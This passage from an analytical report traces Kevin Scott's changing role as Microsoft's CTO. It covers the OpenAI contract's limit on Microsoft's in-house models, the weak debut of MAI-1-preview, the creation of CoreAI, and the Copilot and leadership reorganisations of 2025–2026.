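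He also repeated the routing argument: "You don't always need to send every prompt to the most expensive model." Microsoft now had a "big enough portfolio" of models, he said, to do this widely. In *Microsoft's AI vision*, another interview that month, he told Shipper that the platform Microsoft offered to other developers mattered even more than the agents it wrote itself.

Patel also asked whether Scott still controlled Microsoft's GPU budget. "No, I don't," Scott said, and then, "Thank god." He agreed that it had been a horrible job. He did not say when he had given it up or who had taken it over, so the change could have come before or after Suleyman's arrival. But by May 2025 Scott was defending the division of labour between OpenAI and Microsoft without controlling the GPU budget. He was also "not super plugged into" the talks about hosting Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on Azure.

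His later appearances add little on this subject. TechCrunch (2025) advertised his session at its Disrupt conference that October as covering the "landmark partnership with OpenAI", which shows only what the organisers expected him to discuss. *Startups can do more right now with AI*, Microsoft's write-up of a talk he gave to startup founders, reports that he encouraged them to use what existing tools could do.

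At the Cisco AI Summit on 3 February 2026, he said much the same to large companies. According to theCUBE Research's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026), he said models were "already far more capable" than what most organisations used them for. Quartr's *Microsoft (MSFT) Cisco AI Summit 2026 summary* (2026) reports that he also discussed coding agents, computer science education and shrinking populations. Neither account mentions OpenAI or Microsoft's own models, but both are short summaries and may omit relevant remarks.

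Scott's argument therefore hardly changed between May 2024 and May 2025, except that he put more emphasis on OpenAI as a customer. After that, his recorded remarks were mostly about how people used AI rather than who should build it. In November 2025, after Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement, Suleyman announced a team to build the most advanced models in-house. Microsoft no longer planned to rely only on the arrangement Scott had said he rather liked, and he does not seem to have explained the change in public.

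### The limit on Microsoft's own models

Suleyman explained the old arrangement much less cheerfully than Scott did. He told Kahn in 2026 that Microsoft had been "very much only able to train" its own models at the size of small language models, because the agreement with OpenAI prohibited anything bigger. Six months earlier, in an interview with Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, he had called the restriction "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

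Other reports also indicate that the contract restricted Microsoft. According to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reported that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI. According to Goldman and Kahn, the limits already applied when Suleyman joined in March 2024, so they were in force when Scott wrote his LinkedIn reply. Scott managed the partnership, so he almost certainly knew about them.

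A restriction to small models seems inconsistent with Microsoft training one with 500 billion parameters, which would not normally be called small. Goldman and Kahn suggest that the limit may have applied to computing power rather than the number of parameters, but they did not give the threshold.

The two can differ a great deal. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations needed to train a language model at

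C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. In a conventional model, N is the total number of parameters. In a "mixture of experts", each token passes through only some parts of the network, so N can be much smaller than the total. MAI-Thinking-1, a Microsoft model from 2026, has 1 trillion parameters but uses 35 billion for each token, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*.

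MAI-1 could have had 500 billion parameters and still have stayed under a limit on computing power if Microsoft designed it as a mixture of experts or trained it on relatively little data. Training a conventional model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Training a mixture of experts that used 35 billion parameters per token on the same data would take about 2 × 10²⁴, or one-fourteenth as many, regardless of its total number of parameters.

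This is only a possibility, because Microsoft has not published the design of the model that The Information described. It did describe MAI-1-preview, which it released for public testing in August 2025, as a mixture of experts. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* says the division used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train MAI-1-preview and calls it the division's first foundation model "trained end-to-end". It does not give the number of parameters.

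At a plausible 40% of their theoretical speed, 15,000 H100s could do the 35-billion-parameter training run above in about four days and the 500-billion-parameter one in about two months. The number of chips is therefore not enough to tell how close Microsoft came to the limit unless the length of the training is also known.

It is also unclear whether MAI-1-preview was the MAI-1 of 2024. The name suggests it was, but a model on schedule for a possible debut in May 2024 would have been very late by August 2025. The description "first" also seems to conflict with The Information's March 2025 report that a family of MAI models was already trained. Perhaps those models started from someone else's work, or Microsoft AI was counting only models it had released.

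### The weak debut of MAI-1-preview

MAI-1-preview came 13th on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes on their answers (Çelebi, 2025, *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*). Microsoft AI planned to try it for some text tasks in Copilot, but Kahn reported that it was never widely released. This was a poor result for a project that reporters had first described 15 months earlier as a rival to GPT-4, and well short of the near-parity that The Information's sources had claimed in March.

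The result fits Scott's prediction that OpenAI would set the pace, and anyone who had built Copilot around MAI-1 would have regretted it. But if the contract limited Microsoft's models, their weakness was partly a consequence of the arrangement he was defending. It is then not evidence that the arrangement was wise, because Microsoft might have done better without the limit.

Suleyman had an obvious interest in blaming the contract, since he ran the division that produced the model. According to The Decoder, he also complained for weeks that OpenAI was not sharing what it owed Microsoft, and Microsoft's teams had trouble understanding how OpenAI's newer models reasoned step by step. He told Kahn that Microsoft would need two to three years to catch up with the top laboratories even after the limit was gone. The limit probably caused some of that gap, but not all of it.

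### How both accounts could be true

Scott and Suleyman can both be right if Scott was describing how the two companies divided the work and Suleyman was explaining why Microsoft did not build more powerful models. In Scott's account, OpenAI trained the frontier models and Microsoft trained others that were cheaper, more specialised or less powerful. On this reading, MAI-1 had many parameters but used too little computing power to reach the frontier, and Suleyman was speaking loosely when he called everything below the limit "small".

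It also helps explain Scott's wording. He said that OpenAI trained the frontier models and that Microsoft liked the arrangement, which could be true even if the contract required it. He never said that Microsoft was free to train its own and had chosen not to. In 2019 he had judged a partnership to be the fastest way to catch up with Google, and he may have found a restriction on Microsoft's own models acceptable in return. Still, investors who heard him call Microsoft's work "complementary" in September 2024 would reasonably have assumed that this was purely a strategic choice.

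This reading is wrong if Suleyman meant "small" literally and The Information was right about a conventional model with 500 billion parameters. In that case, either Microsoft never carried out the reported plan or Suleyman exaggerated the restriction. The first seems more likely, because The Information described a model that was still in training and had no settled purpose or launch date.

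## How the division of work changed in 2025 and 2026

Scott lost several engineering teams in January 2025. Microsoft later agreed to new terms with OpenAI that allowed Suleyman to train the kind of model Scott had been happy to leave to OpenAI. In March 2026, Suleyman lost responsibility for Copilot.

### The CoreAI group

In January 2025 Nadella created an engineering division called CoreAI – Platform and Tools, led by Jay Parikh, a former Meta executive, as executive vice president. Parikh's job was to build the software that Microsoft and its customers use to make and run AI applications and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user). In *Introducing CoreAI*, Nadella (2025) told staff that the division would combine Microsoft's developer division, its AI Platform team and "some key teams from the Office of the CTO", which was Scott's office.

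Nadella named three of those teams. Judging by their names, AI Supercomputer worked on the machines for training large models, and AI Agentic Runtimes worked on the software that agents run on. Engineering Thrive dealt with developers' productivity, which Parikh would now lead across the whole company. The word "some" implies that Scott's office kept other teams, but Nadella did not list them.

In the memo, Nadella gave Kevin Scott no new responsibility. He wrote that Parikh would work closely with "Scott, Rajesh, Charlie, Mustafa, and Kevin", and that "Scott" would continue to lead Cloud + AI. "Scott" is Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, and "Kevin" is Kevin Scott.

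The supercomputer team was probably Scott's biggest loss. One of his reasons for the OpenAI deal had been to learn what infrastructure to build, and in May 2024 he was still the executive presenting the supercomputers on stage. Parikh also got Jason Taylor, Microsoft's deputy CTO according to Neowin's *Microsoft forms a new AI org with a former Meta executive*. Four months later, Scott told Patel that he no longer controlled the GPU budget. Neither Scott nor Nadella connected that change to the CoreAI memo.

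Nadella may have wanted these teams in a product division once their work had matured. A CTO's office can reasonably start a project, but it is awkward to run a platform for outside customers from there. Even so, Scott had fewer engineers afterwards and less room to decide system architecture alone, since Parikh now ran much of the system and Nadella asked the two of them and four other executives to improve the "entire tech stack" together.

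Suleyman kept all his teams. Parikh's division would also develop GitHub Copilot, the assistant for programmers, so at least three executives were now building products under the Copilot name.

### The revised OpenAI agreement

On 1 October 2025 Nadella made Judson Althoff chief executive of Microsoft's commercial business to give himself more time for AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Satya Nadella reshuffles Microsoft’s executive team* (2025). He used that time for unusually hands-on work. Kahn describes him visiting a team of engineers in January 2026 to show them a system he had built himself, using an AI coding tool, to control several AI agents. A chief executive this involved has less need for someone else to coordinate the AI strategy, though he may want a technical adviser even more.

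That autumn Microsoft also accepted OpenAI's plan to restructure, in return for a 27% stake. The agreement also let OpenAI make deals with other cloud providers and let Microsoft work with other companies' models. In November Microsoft committed to investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and began offering its Claude models on Azure. Kahn adds that Claude made it possible to build Copilot Cowork, an agent for business customers.

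Suleyman gained the most from the new terms. He told Kahn that Microsoft could now build larger and more capable models, which the old contract had not allowed. In November he set up a Superintelligence team to build them. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, but Microsoft also used the word for its effort to build frontier models.

Microsoft's deadline for this work is 2032, when it loses access to OpenAI's technology. Suleyman wants the company to be self-sufficient before 2030. In spring 2026 he estimated that catching up would take two to three years, which points to 2028 or 2029. If he is right, Microsoft would have roughly three years to spare, but such forecasts often slip, and the leading laboratories will keep advancing.

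The effect on Scott is less clear. Nadella had put him in charge of partnerships in 2024, so his workload could have grown now that Microsoft had a second important AI partner and a new contract with the first. But Kahn does not say who negotiated either deal, so neither can be credited to Scott.

Only part of Scott's public argument still held. Dividing requests between cheap models and a frontier model still made sense, and the frontier model could now come from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But Suleyman had permission, a team and a timetable for ending the arrangement in which OpenAI trained the frontier models.

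### The leaked chart of November 2025

According to Ad Hoc News' *Microsoft’s AI Overhaul* (2025), Business Insider obtained a chart of Nadella's 16 direct reports, which became public on 25 November 2025. Briefly's *Leaked Microsoft organizational chart shows the 16 executives helping Satya Nadella* quotes passages that call Scott "one of the most influential AI executives at Microsoft". They list him as CTO and executive vice president of AI and research, responsible for defining the company's long-term technology strategy.

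Ten months after the CoreAI memo, Scott still reported to Nadella and still had AI in his title. The words "and research" fit his statement in 2024 that Microsoft Research reported to him. "Long-term technology strategy" is vaguer than the list of duties in Nadella's 2024 memo, but the phrase is Business Insider's and may not be Microsoft's.

Ad Hoc News wrote that people inside Microsoft called the group an "AI War Room", but it included the chief marketing officer and the head of legal affairs, so the name is not very literal. Scott was one of Nadella's 16 direct reports, which shows that he had access to Nadella, but not how often Nadella took his advice.

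### Copilot moves to Jacob Andreou

Rajesh Jha, who ran the business version of Copilot, announced on 12 March 2026 that he would retire on 1 July after more than 35 years at Microsoft. *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes* (Jha and Nadella, 2026) named four executive vice presidents who would report to Nadella in Jha's place: Perry Clarke, Charles Lamanna, Pavan Davuluri and Ryan Roslansky.

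Five days later Nadella merged the consumer and business versions of Copilot. He put Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had joined Microsoft the year before and worked under Suleyman, in charge of design, product, growth and engineering for both. Andreou became EVP of Copilot and reported to Nadella. Suleyman remained responsible for the models. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman each wrote to staff about the change, and neither mentioned Scott.

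Nadella set three aims for Suleyman's models, with business customers in mind: better evaluation results, lower costs for running Microsoft's products, and research advances. Suleyman told his staff that he could now focus all his energy on "our Superintelligence efforts" and supply Microsoft with models over the next five years. He also wrote that Microsoft had settled its long-term plan for the computing power he needed. Andreou would keep a secondary reporting line to him, and Suleyman would stay involved in much of the division's daily work.

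Kahn wrote that Nadella had "stripped" Suleyman of his responsibility for consumer products. Microsoft objected to that description, and after publication Fortune added the company's response that Suleyman had been "an active participant in his team's restructuring". GeekWire had reported more neutrally in March that Microsoft was narrowing his role.

Suleyman wrote in his email that he had been working with other leaders on unifying Copilot for some time. This supports Microsoft's version, although few executives would tell their staff that they had been demoted. The product's record supports Kahn's. A year after Suleyman arrived, the consumer Copilot had about 20 million weekly users and had stopped growing, while ChatGPT was growing toward 900 million. A major upgrade to Copilot in 2025 did not help.

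Both are probably partly right. Suleyman helped plan the change, and Nadella would have had much less reason to make it if Copilot had succeeded. The new contract also made the remaining job more attractive than it would have been in 2024.

The more important part of the announcement for Scott was that Nadella put Andreou, Roslansky, Lamanna, Clarke and Suleyman on a new Copilot leadership team to coordinate the assistant, the platform under it, the Office applications and the models. In the March 2024 memo published by Microsoft, Nadella had relied on Scott to keep AI initiatives "coherent across the breadth of Microsoft". Copilot was the AI initiative that most obviously needed this coordination, and Nadella now gave the job to five other people and joined their weekly meetings himself.

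This suggests that by then Scott's "cross-company orchestration" did not cover Copilot, Microsoft's most important AI product. It does not prove that he lost a duty, because there is no sign that he had ever coordinated Copilot in practice.

### A new head for Microsoft Research

Microsoft Research also got a new leader that month. Peter Lee, who had led it since September 2022, became president of Microsoft Science, which covers the physical, biological and medical sciences. Lee said he wanted fewer management responsibilities and more time for technical work. Igor Tsyganskiy succeeded him. He became executive vice president of Microsoft Research and stayed on as the company's chief information security officer, GeekWire reported.

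GeekWire does not say whom Tsyganskiy reports to, and his rank is not enough to tell. Most executive vice presidents at Microsoft report to Nadella, but Arun Ulag, who became one in April 2026, reports to Guthrie. Tsyganskiy could therefore report to Scott, to Nadella or, given his other job, to someone in security.

Whether Microsoft Research still reports to Scott matters because it was the largest organisation he had said was his. If it does, he oversees one of the world's biggest industrial research laboratories. If not, he may have few staff left, since the GenAI team moved to Suleyman in 2024 and three teams from his own office moved to Parikh in 2025. The last known evidence that it was his is his title on the November 2025 chart, four months before Lee stepped aside.

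### The end of the senior leadership team

In May 2026 Business Insider reported that Nadella had abolished the senior leadership team, which Scott had joined in 2017 and Suleyman in 2024. A person who works closely with Nadella said, "We quietly retired what's known as the SLT." The report relied on unnamed insiders and internal documents. The Next Web's *Nadella quietly dismantled Microsoft's leadership structure* summarizes that report, so it is not independent confirmation.

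Several smaller groups took over. Nadella, Brad Smith, Amy Hood, Althoff and Amy Coleman, the chief people officer, meet at least weekly to discuss company-wide operations and governance. About 35 engineering and product leaders form a second group, and the leaders of Copilot meet Nadella separately. Scott is not in the first group. He may well be in the second, but Business Insider names only a few of its members.

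Business Insider also lists only Lamanna, Andreou and Roslansky as the Copilot leadership team, but Kahn, writing the same month, still included Suleyman and Clarke. Perhaps Suleyman had stopped attending meetings, or Business Insider counted only the people in one meeting.

An organisation chart that Business Insider saw showed Suleyman overseeing roughly 650 employees. *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Andreou had 11,000 by late June, about 17 times as many. The comparison exaggerates Suleyman's fall, because a laboratory that trains models needs computing power and a few hundred specialists more than a large staff. His Superintelligence team had about 500 people at the end of March, so it may still have been growing.

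The Next Web went further, writing that the rest of the company had absorbed the AI division that Suleyman was hired to build. That is fair for Copilot, but Suleyman was still in charge of the models, and in June 2026 Microsoft released seven under the MAI name. Its models that year included MAI-Thinking-1, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. This design lowers running costs, one of the aims Nadella had set in March.

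Business Insider's only statement about Scott's position was that he "remains a close advisor to Nadella", and it described no change in his job. The statement appears in a passage about longtime leaders who had left or moved into "reduced or focused roles". The photographs above the passage show Scott in the top row with Jha and Charlie Bell, the former head of security. The bottom row shows Suleyman with Asha Sharma and Hayete Gallot, who had both just received bigger jobs, so Scott's inclusion in the photographs does not imply that he was demoted.

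"Adviser" is ambiguous at Microsoft. Jha planned to stay on as an adviser after he retired, and one insider said that some longtime leaders might advise for six to 12 months after giving up control. Scott's case looks different because he was still CTO and Business Insider mentioned no successor. Business Insider also wrote that Bell no longer had anyone reporting to him and that Suleyman had 650 people, but it gave no number for Scott that would help clarify his role.

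More of the new leadership changed in the autumn. Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported on 1 October that Lee and Roslansky were leaving the company. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, reported that Microsoft had moved two executives to Lamanna and one to Andreou. Roslansky would advise Nadella until the end of the year.

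### Scott's title and duties

Scott is still Microsoft's chief technology officer, but he may no longer be an executive vice president of AI. Microsoft's biography of him, *Kevin Scott*, gives only the first title. It describes his work as "driving the technical vision to achieve Microsoft's mission" and making the company a good place for engineers, developers and researchers. It does not mention OpenAI or any team that reports to him.

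That is weak evidence that he lost the second title. The biography is undated, and because it leaves out the OpenAI partnership, it is more likely to be old than to reflect a recent demotion. Webex's *Systems & AI*, the page for his appearance at Cisco's summit in February 2026, also lists him as chief technology officer, but it adds little because its biography repeats Microsoft's wording. The leaked chart of November 2025, which listed both titles, is better evidence because Microsoft made it for internal use.

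Scott's duties are less clear than his title. Nadella has not publicly withdrawn the strategy role he gave Scott in 2024, and in May 2025 Scott said that he still spent much of his time on OpenAI. Microsoft has since renegotiated its partnership with OpenAI, and no one has said publicly whether Scott still manages it.
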